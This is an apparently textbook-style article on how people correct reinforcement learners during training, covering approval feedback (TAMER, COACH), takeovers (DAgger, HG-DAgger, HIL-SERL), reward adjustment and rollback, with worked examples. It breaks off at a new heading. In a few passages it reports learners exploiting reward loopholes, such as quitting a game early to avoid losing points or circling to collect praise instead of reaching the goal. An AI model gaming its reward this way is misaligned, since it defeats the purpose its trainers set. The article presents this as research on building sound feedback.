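# Correcting AI systems while they learn: human intervention in training as feedback

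## What it means to correct a system while it learns

People who train AI systems often watch the training and change its course before it ends. A person may press a key to mark a robot's movement as good or bad, take the controls from a driving program for a few seconds, change the scoring rule in a game-playing program's training, or stop a training run and go back to an earlier version. These are all interventions, meaning things a person does during training that change what the system does, what earns it reward, or whether training continues. The system in training is called the learner, and the person or team that watches it and can change the training is called the supervisor. Most of the research belongs to a branch of machine learning called human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, though some of its ideas come from control engineering and from the study of how animals and people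 learn.

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe an ideal in which an engineer designs the reward, the inputs and outputs, and the learning algorithm, then does nothing except fix bugs. They argue that this often fails because real tasks are complicated, rewards are hard to specify, and some mistakes are too dangerous to leave to trial and error. Their example is a robot that learns household chores. Its engineers move it from simulation to practice rooms to real houses, adjust its rewards and sensors along the way, and step in when it is about to damage itself, break something valuable or hurt someone.

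### Learning from reward and learning from examples

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a number called the reward signal, and changes its behaviour so that this number tends to go up. The learner's policy is its current rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training consists of changing that policy.

One example is a system that learns to plug in a USB cable with a real robot arm, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The cable lies loose on a table, in varying positions, and the arm has to pick up the connector, push it into a slot and let go. At each step, the policy takes in camera images and readings from the arm, and outputs a small movement and a command to open, close or hold the gripper. A separate classifier uses camera images to detect whether the task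 is complete. The reward is positive on completion and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty that discourages needless gripper movements. The researchers typically train such a classifier beforehand on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which take around five minutes to collect.

A reward that comes only at the end leaves a puzzle. The arm may have made a hundred small movements before the plug went in, and some of them helped while others wasted time. Working out which earlier action a signal refers to is the problem of credit assignment. Many algorithms handle it with a value estimate, which is the learner's prediction of the total reward that will follow from a situation or action. In a simple version, the algorithm adjusts the estimate after every step:

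**new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate)**

Suppose the arm passes through only two situations, "far from the slot" and "near the slot". Both estimates start at 0, success gives a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.5. After the first success, the estimate for "near" rises to 0.5. The estimate for "far" stays at 0, because the estimate for "near" was still 0 when the arm arrived there. After the second success, "far" rises to 0.25 and "near" to 0.75. The effect of the reward spreads backwards in this way, and the policy shifts towards actions that lead to higher estimates. Most systems also multiply the reward by a fixed factor for each step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a success that takes 100 steps counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, so faster insertions score higher.

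Imitation learning can work without a reward signal. A person performs the task while software records each situation and the action the person took, and training then fits the policy to reproduce those actions. This direct copying is called behavioural cloning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate well and that good demonstrations are expensive to collect.

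Luo and colleagues used both methods. They recorded 20 to 30 human demonstrations, then let the arm practise by reinforcement learning while a person stood ready to correct it. After two and a half hours, the arm succeeded at the USB task in 100% of trials and took 6.7 seconds on average. A policy that learned by imitation alone succeeded in 26% and took 13.4 seconds. Both policies used the same amount of human data, but only the first also learned from its own practice. The gap in success rates varied widely by task. It was 100% against 95% for pressing a cable into a clip, and 100% against 2% for fitting a timing belt over two pulleys.

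### Four kinds of intervention

Ways of intervening differ mainly in how much information they carry and how quickly they take effect. The timescales in the table are rough.

| Intervention | What the supervisor does | What it tells the learner | Usual timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Signals approval or disapproval | How good the behaviour was, with no hint of what would have been better | Seconds |
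| Takeover or blocking | Controls the learner for a while and hands control back, or stops a chosen action before it takes effect | After a takeover, what to do in that situation; after blocking, only what to avoid | Seconds to minutes |
| Reward adjustment | Adds, removes or reweights a reward signal | A changed standard for all later behaviour | Hours to months |
| Pausing or rolling back a run | Stops training, or restores a saved earlier version of the learner | Nothing directly | Hours to months |

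Evaluative feedback requires the least of the supervisor. Zhang and colleagues explain that the person has to judge the behaviour accurately but doesn't have to be good at the task. They cite an experiment in which a learner trained on this kind of feedback outperformed its trainers.

A takeover requires more of the supervisor, who has to show the right action in time. In the USB experiment, whenever the operator moved a 3D mouse, those movements replaced the policy's own. The software stored the corrections alongside the original demonstrations, and the learner trained on them. The operator stepped in often at the start and less often as the arm improved. In Luo and colleagues' experience, the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these push the value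 estimates too high, particularly early on, and can make training unstable. A likely reason is that the algorithm credits the situation before the intervention with a success that the learner could not yet have reached alone. The same team judged live correction impractical when training an arm to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, so they relied on 30 demonstrations recorded in advance.

Blocking gives the learner much less information than a takeover, though it resembles a very short one. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid world where the goal square gives a reward of 1 and each lava square gives a penalty of 200. When the learner chooses a step into lava, the supervisor withholds the action from the environment, leaves the learner on its square, and sends it a penalty at least as large as the lava's. The learner becomes less likely to choose that step again, but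 it can't tell that a person was involved, because the environment could have produced exactly the same data. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat blocking as strong negative feedback.

Reward adjustment changes the standard by which a system's actions are judged, rather than correcting a single action. It is the central idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers of large language models use to steer them towards what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) identifies the method's distinctive feature as letting people define and refine the objective during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning fixes it in advance. In a common version, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, a model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward signal. Zhang and colleagues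 report that judgements on as little as 1% of the learner's actions can be enough, so the supervisor need not be present all the time. People adjust rewards because the original ones often have loopholes. Kaufmann and colleagues mention, for example, a learner that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

Pausing or rolling back a run is the bluntest of the four. Training software can save copies of the learner at intervals, and the supervisor can discard everything after a given copy. The restored learner has no trace of what went wrong, so it may well develop the same fault again unless the supervisor also changes something, such as the reward signal or the training data.

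### The feedback loop

In each case the supervisor observes how far the behaviour is from what it should be, makes a correction, and observes again. Control engineers call such an arrangement a feedback loop, and its simplest version fits in one line:

**next error = present error − K × observed error**

K is the gain, the ratio of the correction to the error that prompted it. Suppose the robot arm brings the plug down 8 millimetres to the left of the slot, the supervisor measures the error exactly, and each correction takes effect before the next attempt. If K is 0.5, each correction halves the error, leaving 4 millimetres, then 2, then 1. With K at 0.1 it would take 20 corrections to get below 1 millimetre, and with K at 1 a single correction would remove the whole error.

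This illustration does not model any real system. A real policy has many adjustable numbers, and a correction in one situation can change behaviour in others. A real training system also has no single setting for the gain, K. The strength of a correction depends on the step size of the algorithm, the size of the reward or penalty, and how often the algorithm trains on the corrected data, so designers who choose these are setting the gain, whether or not they think of it that way. The USB system shows how much the frequency of training can matter. Half of each batch of training data comes from a store of human demonstrations and corrections, and half from a store of everything recorded during practice. If the human store held 5,000 steps and the practice store 50,000, a step from the human store would come up ten times as often as one from the practice store.

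The loop can fail in three ways:

- **Delay:** the correction arrives late and answers an error that has since changed, so a gain that works well with prompt corrections can be too high with slow ones.
- **Noise:** the observed error differs from the real one, because people judge inconsistently or behaviour varies by chance, and a high gain passes more of that variation on to the learner.
- **Overcorrection:** the correction carries the learner past the target or into a new fault, as when a K of 1.5 turns an error of 8 millimetres to the left into one of 4 millimetres to the right.

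### Turing's child machine and Skinner's shaping

The idea of teaching a machine by reward is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) doubted that programmers could write an adult mind line by line, and proposed writing a simple "child programme" and educating it. His teaching rule could describe reinforcement learning today. A punishment signal should make the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal should make the events that led up to it more likely. He added that the rule doesn't assume the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, as supervisors of AI systems usually still are.

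Turing thought that reward and punishment could be only part of the teaching, because they carry so little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. A yes-or-no signal can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so identifying one action among 1,024 takes ten signals, whereas a person who takes over can show the action at once. Turing proposed adding "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

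A year later the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *How to Teach Animals*, explained how much a trainer can do with reward alone. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a much later study of animal training, traces the first use of the word "shaping" to this article, although other writers had described the procedure before. Shaping means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. To get a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first rewards any movement at all, then only turns towards the cupboard, then only steps closer, and at last only movements that bring the nose near the handle. Skinner reckoned that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes. If the trainer holds back the reward for too long, the dog may lose what it has already learned, and the trainer has to go back a stage. (Engineers also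 speak of "reward shaping", by which they mean altering a reward signal to make learning easier.)

Skinner wrote that delaying a reward by even one second destroys much of its effect. Since nobody can deliver food that fast, he had the trainer use a clicking noise that the dog had come to associate with food. He also saw that people shape one another without meaning to. His example is a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. The child gets louder, the mother gets used to the new level, and soon she answers only a still louder call. Skinner advised answering the child when it speaks at an acceptable volume and never rewarding the shouting.

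## Approving and disapproving of behaviour as it happens

When a supervisor presses a key for "good" or "bad", the algorithm receives a timestamped positive or negative number, and the designer has to decide beforehand what that number means. It could be a reward, whose total the learner should maximise, a judgement that the action was right or wrong, or a judgement that the action was better or worse than what the learner usually does.

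The choice between treating feedback as a judgement and treating it as a reward can determine whether the learner ever finishes its task. Suppose a robot starts at A in a corridor of three squares, A, B and the goal. From B it can step forward to the goal, which ends the attempt, or back to A. The supervisor presses "good" twice for every step forward and "bad" once for every step back, so the steps score +2 and −1. Anyone watching would take this to mean "go forward", and a learner that treats each press as a judgement of the step will do that. A learner that tries to maximise its total reward can score higher by walking back and forth between A and B, because every round trip adds +1 and reaching the goal ends the attempt.

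### TAMER: predicting the supervisor's approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated a press as a verdict on what the learner had just done. Their algorithm, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fits a model of the supervisor's judgement, H(s, a), which is the approval that this person would give to action a in situation s. It repeats four steps:

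1. Add up any presses since the last time step.
2. If the total is not zero, compare it with the approval that the model predicted for the last action, and adjust the model to shrink the error.
3. Observe the new situation and predict the approval for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction, and wait for the next time step.

Silence changes nothing, since the supervisor may be looking away or may have stopped because the learner is already good enough.

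In Tetris, a few presses can change the model's predictions for many placements. Knox and Stone treat the final placement of a falling piece as an action, and their model predicts approval from the changes that a placement makes to the board. Suppose it tracks only two changes, new holes and completed lines, with both weights at 0 and a step size of 0.1. The learner leaves two holes and the supervisor presses "bad" once. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1, and the weight on holes changes by 0.1 × −1 × 2 = −0.2. The model now predicts −0.2 for any placement that leaves one hole and −0.6 for any that leaves three, including on boards that the supervisor has never seen.

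Nothing in the loop adds up future approval, so TAMER needs no separate value estimate. The supervisor can think ahead instead, and can approve at once of a placement that clears no lines but makes room for the next piece. This removes most of the credit assignment problem and leaves a simpler one, that of predicting a label from examples. (In faster tasks, TAMER shares each press among the actions of the preceding moments.)

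TAMER doesn't need random exploration in many tasks either. The learner picks the action with the highest predicted approval, so if the supervisor keeps disapproving of that action, its predicted approval eventually drops below another's and the learner tries the other one. This works only if the supervisor can recognise good actions. If nobody knows that a better action exists, the learner may never find it.

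Nine people trained Tetris learners without being told anything about the algorithm. They practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. By the third game, the learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The researchers set this against results that others had published for methods without a human supervisor:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best |
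|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| A method that learns value estimates (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search with reinforcement learning | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games but finished thousands of times behind. Most participants had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner any further. What they could teach this particular model therefore limited its final performance, and more games would not have improved it.

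The other test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people each trained three learners for 20 attempts, and Knox and Stone discarded each person's first learner as practice. They compared the rest with two versions of Sarsa(λ), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, TAMER beat the version tuned for 3 attempts throughout. It beat the version tuned for 20 for the first five attempts, after which the two were about level. Learners with the best five supervisors outperformed both versions, while those with the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four participants without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

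### What goes wrong when approval counts as reward

The corridor shows why TAMER ignores future rewards. A reward is multiplied by the discount factor once for each step before it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal from A is worth 2 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.98, while walking to and fro for ever is worth 2 − 0.99 + 0.98 × 2 − 0.97 and so on, or about 51. At B, finishing is worth 2 and turning back is worth about 49. The supervisor would have to press "good" about fifty times for the last step to make finishing worthwhile, and with a discount factor of 1 no number of presses would be enough. With a discount factor below about 0.82, the robot finishes. At 0, TAMER's setting, the robot compares only the +2 for finishing with the −1 for turning back.

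Knox and Stone (2014) found in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that people praise AI learners more than they criticise them. They re-examined the records of 46 people who had trained learners in Tetris and Mountain Car. Of these, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris learners could not clear even ten lines a game, yet their trainers still praised more than they criticised. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) explores how this bias relates to a robot's appearance.

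To see what this bias does, Knox and Stone used each of the 19 Mountain Car supervisors' approval models as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. All 19 learners ended up with the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. The learners collected more predicted approval as their driving got worse, and the five that the researchers watched at a discount factor of 1 were all going round in circles.

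Those supervisors had originally trained short-sighted learners, so they might have pressed differently for a far-sighted one. A further experiment tested this. Participants recruited online each trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, and saw the results of their presses as they went. Each robot had one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. In every group, the learners that never reached the goal were those whose supervisors had given the most reward relative to punishment. Some people adapted, and most of those who trained the most far-sighted learners gave more punishment than reward. But 35 of the 42 approval models that remained after screening contained at least one circuit with a positive total reward, so a learner with a discount factor of 1 would have kept circling instead of reaching the goal.

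*People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why sensible people would reward a learner for going in circles. On this view, someone who presses "good" is telling the learner what it should be doing, and so has no reason to check whether the learner could exploit the rewards. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, cite that work as behavioural evidence that people do not typically use feedback as an immediate reward for each step.

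Ignoring future reward also has drawbacks, because the supervisor has to judge every stretch of the route and the learner learns only the route. Knox and Stone therefore tried another fix. They had the robot keep counting future reward but sent it back to the start when it reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off its reward. In the corridor, walking from A to the goal and starting again earns +2 on every step, which is worth 200 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 51 for going back and forth.

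The repair worked on the grid, where success was now about equal for all discount factors below 1. The researchers then selected the learners that had reached the goal five times in training and blocked the best route. Of the far-sighted learners, which had a discount factor of 0.99, 9 out of 19 found another way, compared with 1 out of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower settings. The far-sighted learners seem to have learned where the goal was as well as how to get there.

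However, this learner could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about forty times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that concentrates on squares near the learner, as most practical ones do, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise had made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones. Restarting the task therefore helps in small problems but may not work in large ones.

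### COACH: judging an action against the learner's usual behaviour

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same approval throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest path around them. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 for punishment to 50 for reward.

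The first step of that third round was the same for everyone, but people rated it differently depending on how their dog had behaved before. Those whose dog had been bad gave it an average of +9.8, those whose dog had been alright gave −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave −10.8. The detour was progress for a bad dog but not for the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage:

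**advantage of an action = value of taking that action now − average value of what the policy would do now**

Suppose a learner can choose among three actions worth 2, 6 and 10. If it nearly always chooses the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +4 and the supervisor praises it. Once the learner reliably chooses the middle action, that action's advantage falls to 0 and the supervisor can stop praising it. If the learner later settles on the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −4. Skinner's shaping follows the same pattern.

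The ratings match the advantage only loosely, though. An alright dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet it received the lowest average rating. Participants apparently compared the dog with the ideal path as well as with its own past behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the policy, but weaker evidence that it follows the advantage formula.

If the supervisor is already supplying the advantage, the algorithm doesn't have to estimate it. It can change the policy directly, and this is what MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm does. They named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the software acts and another part criticises. In COACH, the person is the critic. The basic update is:

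**change in policy settings = step size × feedback × (gradient of π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a))**

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and the gradient is the direction to move the settings to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner trying some actions more often than others.

In a simple example, a policy has a single setting that starts at 0, which makes a step forward 50% likely. With a step size of 1, one press of "good" after a step forward raises the probability to 62%, and another raises it to 71%. One press of "bad" at the start would have lowered it to 38%. If the feedback equals the advantage, these small updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

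Under COACH's rule, any praise makes an action more likely, but TAMER can make a praised action less likely when the supervisor begins to praise less. Suppose a burst of presses has taught TAMER to predict an approval of 5 for standing still, and it predicts 4 for moving forward. The robot correctly stands still, and the supervisor, by now taking this for granted, presses "good" only once. With a step size of 0.5, TAMER's prediction for standing still falls from 5 to 3, halfway to the 1 it received. That is below 4, so the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this reversal on a real wheeled robot.

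The researchers also trained the robot with COACH to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball and shuttling between two objects. Each took less than two minutes, including checks. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that the supervisor built up from parts. The supervisor in these trials was a member of the research team who knew how COACH worked, so the results show what the algorithm can do with an expert supervisor but little about how well it would work with the public.

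Shah and colleagues analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback: an immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for right or wrong, and the advantage. They found that it should converge properly with the advantage but can settle on a poor policy with the other two. This is because COACH leaves out the discount factor and so values a distant reward as much as an immediate one.

In one example, the learner starts in the middle of a row of five squares. It collects rewards of 4 and then 10 if it goes left, and 10 and then 0 if it goes right. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. If the task's γ is 0.5, the learner should go right, but COACH goes left.

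E-COACH, the variant that Shah and colleagues propose, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the attempt began. It also keeps a full record of earlier actions, whereas COACH lets its record fade so that a press affects recent actions most. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, but the proofs assume a perfectly consistent supervisor. The proof for right-or-wrong labels also assumes that approval is added up over an endless series of steps. A task that stops at the goal breaks that assumption, so the circling problem could come back.

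In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) combined COACH with a neural network that works from raw images. Two members of the team taught it to find a gold block in the video game Minecraft and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred presses, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. A version of TAMER with a similar network also learned to find the block, but needed many presses before its behaviour changed. On patrol it often stopped, and in some trials it permanently lost what it had learned.

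The two experts pressed the buttons less often as the COACH learner improved, as the advantage reading predicts. But most of their presses in the block task were negative, whereas Knox and Stone's participants gave mostly positive feedback. Two experts are too few to overturn a pattern found in dozens of people, but their feedback suggests that praise bias is a habit supervisors can drop.

### Live ratings in 2025 and 2026

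Most of this work is now mainly of historical interest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, describes TAMER and COACH as early relatives. It treats a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the method's main starting point. In that paper, people compared clips of behaviour instead of scoring actions as they happened.

Researchers still use live ratings in robotics and games, but they disagree about what a rating means. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the idea that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the main theoretical contribution of this line of work. Yet a recent system called GUIDE uses live ratings directly as a reward at every moment. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which builds on GUIDE, this can outperform other approaches in difficult visual tasks. GUIDE also trains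 a model to predict the ratings, so it can keep learning after the person leaves. Its success suggests that treating ratings as ordinary rewards is a risk to check for, especially in tasks that end at a goal, but not always a mistake.

In GUIDE, learners did much better when the people rating them scored higher on certain cognitive skills. A rater's standards also shift during a session, much as they did with the virtual dog. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore converts ratings into comparisons between moments within a short time window. Suppose a supervisor rates two moments in the first minute 0.6 and 0.8, then rates two better moments in the tenth minute 0.3 and 0.5 because expectations have risen. The ratings fall even though the learner has improved, but the comparison within each pair still holds.

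*CueLearner* (2025) replaces approval and disapproval with relative feedback, in which the supervisor picks from a few options that indicate how to improve an action. A system learning to drive might receive "further left" instead of "bad". This takes hardly more effort than a rating, and the supervisor only needs to know the direction of the best action, not the exact action.

### When to use approval and disapproval

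Approval and disapproval suit tasks that people can judge but cannot easily perform or write a reward for. Knox and Stone mention flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and operating robots with more moving parts than a simple controller can handle. This feedback also suits moments when the supervisor can see that something went badly but can't tell why, and so can't give advice. The supervisor has to be able to see the behaviour and judge its quality within seconds.

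Live approval and disapproval are most useful early in training, when every failed attempt wastes resources. The Tetris scores suggest that relying on this feedback to the end is a mistake, because a learner that only follows approval has trouble improving beyond what its supervisor can recognise. If a dependable measure of success exists, it is probably better to rely on human feedback at the start and on the measured reward for fine-tuning, as Knox and Stone proposed in 2009. They had not yet tested this combination in that study.

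A short-sighted algorithm such as TAMER is the safer default when a task ends at a goal. COACH is a better fit when the supervisor expects to raise standards or stop praising behaviour that has become routine. If the supervisor can show the right action as easily as judge the wrong one, taking over is usually better.

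## Taking over and showing the right action

When a person takes over, they show the learner the right action in a situation it got into by itself. Demonstrations recorded in advance rarely contain such situations, which is the main reason copying them often fails.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

Suppose a person records many laps of careful driving, and training fits a policy to the recordings. The car is near the middle of its lane in almost every recorded moment, because the person keeps it there. The policy copies the person well but takes one bend slightly wide. The recordings contain no example of how to steer from the edge of the road, so the policy's next command is little better than a guess. That command may take the car further from the middle of the lane, where the recordings are even less useful as a guide.

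Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over a run of T steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as:

**extra cost of copying ≤ T² × ε**

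With an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, errors that did not compound would add up to about 1 mistake. The bound is 100 mistakes, or every step wrong. This is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the run's length. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a learner practises predicting each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to work from its own predictions. By the formula they quote, a 1% error rate during practice leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

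More demonstrations of the same kind can lower ε, but they still don't show how to recover.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' answer is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them, and add the answers to all the earlier data.
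4. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, the designer keeps whichever policy does best on a validation test. If the car keeps taking a bend wide, the next round of data contains the edge of the road and the expert's way back from it. With enough rounds, the bound becomes:

**extra cost with DAgger ≤ u × T × ε + a constant**

Here u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert driver could undo any error at a cost of 3, the same 1% error rate over 100 steps gives a bound of 3 plus the constant, compared with 100 for plain copying.

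The ε in this formula is harder to keep small, because it covers the unusual situations that the learner's policies get into as well as the ones the expert encounters. Also, u can be as large as T. If a robot knocks a glass off the table, for example, not even an expert can complete the task. DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of copying, so the method helps most where mistakes are recoverable.

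DAgger outperformed earlier approaches at steering a car in a 3D racing game, where a person was the expert, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program.

### HG-DAgger: letting the supervisor choose when to take over

A planning program can give the right action for any situation. People find this harder because they steer a car partly by feeling how it responds, and in DAgger's simplest form the car never carries out the expert's actions. In another form of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the car follows the expert or the learner, so the steering seems to the expert to lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that people may respond by overcorrecting, much as pilots sometimes do when they make an aircraft oscillate.

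In HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), the person decides when to take over. The learner drives until the supervisor sees it entering an unsafe situation. The supervisor then has sole control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner. The software records the supervisor's actions only during these recoveries and adds them to the training data. (Other variants of DAgger let software choose the moment.)

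Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car in either lane about every 30 metres. All the methods started from a policy that had copied 10,000 of the expert's actions. Over five further rounds, each collected about 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or plain copying, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. In its last round, the learner avoided trouble so well that the supervisor provided fewer corrections than planned.

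DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. It chose at random who controlled each step, and the expert's share fell from 85% in the first round to about 44% in the fifth. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag was spoiling the expert's corrections, but they did not test that explanation separately. They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The expert took over by turning a steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button.

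HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react in time. It also discards everything the learner did well by itself, and it treats each correction as the right answer.

### Takeovers as experience for reinforcement learning

Unlike a learner that only copies corrections, a reinforcement learner can discover that a different action would have worked better, if the system has some way to measure success. HIL-SERL, the USB-plugging system of Luo and colleagues, trains on both the operator's corrections and the robot's own practice. It estimates the value of a movement from its results, whether the operator or the robot made it. This helps explain why the arm outperformed a policy that only imitated.

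HIL-SERL treats a correction like any other experience and makes no special use of the person's decision to step in. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, uses that decision as the reward signal. It penalises the learner for behaviour that leads to a takeover, and uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that leads to as few takeovers as possible. The designer doesn't have to write a task reward, and the supervisor doesn't have to be nearly perfect at the task, because the learner isn't limited to copying the supervisor's corrections.

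But RLIF relies heavily on when the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor tolerates a bad habit, the learner receives no penalty for it. If the supervisor steps in late, the learner is penalized for what it was doing at that moment, which may not be what caused the problem.

### How a rescue can make a mistake look good

When a supervisor rescues a failing attempt and completes the task, the recorded attempt contains a mistake followed by success, which can make the mistake look more valuable than it was. Suppose success is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. The supervisor takes over one step after the mistake, and success comes five steps after the mistake. The mistake then looks worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If the learner alone would have succeeded only one time in five, also after five steps, the mistake's true value is 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.15.

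A supervisor who rescues every failed attempt causes a bigger problem, because the learner can no longer distinguish a sound action from the mistake by their estimated values. Suppose the learner could instead have chosen a sound action from which it succeeds alone half the time, giving that action a true value of about 0.39. If every failure ends in a rescue, both actions always lead to success, and the learner estimates the value of each as 0.77.

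How much of this error gets into the estimate depends on the algorithm. *ReF-HIL*, by a separate group (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points out the danger in Max-Q, a method that learns from recorded outcomes and so takes in all of the error. Many other systems predict the rest of an attempt from the action the learner itself would take next. This limits how much error gets in, but probably doesn't keep it all out, because a neural network that raises its estimate for the supervisor's action tends to raise it for similar actions too.

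One repair is to subtract a penalty when a takeover begins. In the example, the penalty comes one step after the mistake, so the discount factor applies to it once:

**apparent value = 0.77 − chance of a takeover × 0.95 × penalty**

| Action | True value | Every failure rescued, no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake (learner alone succeeds 1 time in 5) | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
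| Sound action (learner alone succeeds 1 time in 2) | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

A penalty of 0.81 works perfectly here because it exactly cancels the success that the supervisor earned. No single penalty would do this in a real task, where some rescues take longer than others. But the penalty of 1 also ranks the two actions correctly, which matters most for the policy. A very small penalty would leave their values so close that chance could easily reverse the ranking.

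Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, used a penalty of this kind to train a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to follow other cars in congestion. The car gained a reward of 10 for success, lost 10 for a collision and lost another 10 when a takeover began, the same ratio as a penalty of 1 in the table. They penalise only the first step of a takeover, because the later steps show the supervisor driving well, which the learner should not avoid. Most of their comparisons used a software model of a human driver as the supervisor, so the results give little evidence of how the penalty works with real people's timing.

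ReF-HIL addresses the leak by training a second value estimate on demonstrations, the part of each rescue that the supervisor controlled through to success, and attempts that the supervisor marked as beyond recovery. In the example, this estimate would value the supervisor's first action at 0.95⁴, or 0.81, but would not connect that success with the mistake before it. The main value estimate then uses the second one as a reference. Training pushes the value of up to the last ten learner actions before a takeover below that of the action the reference policy would have chosen in the same situation. The mistake may still look worth more than 0.15, but it no longer looks worth more than a good alternative.

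### When people really step in

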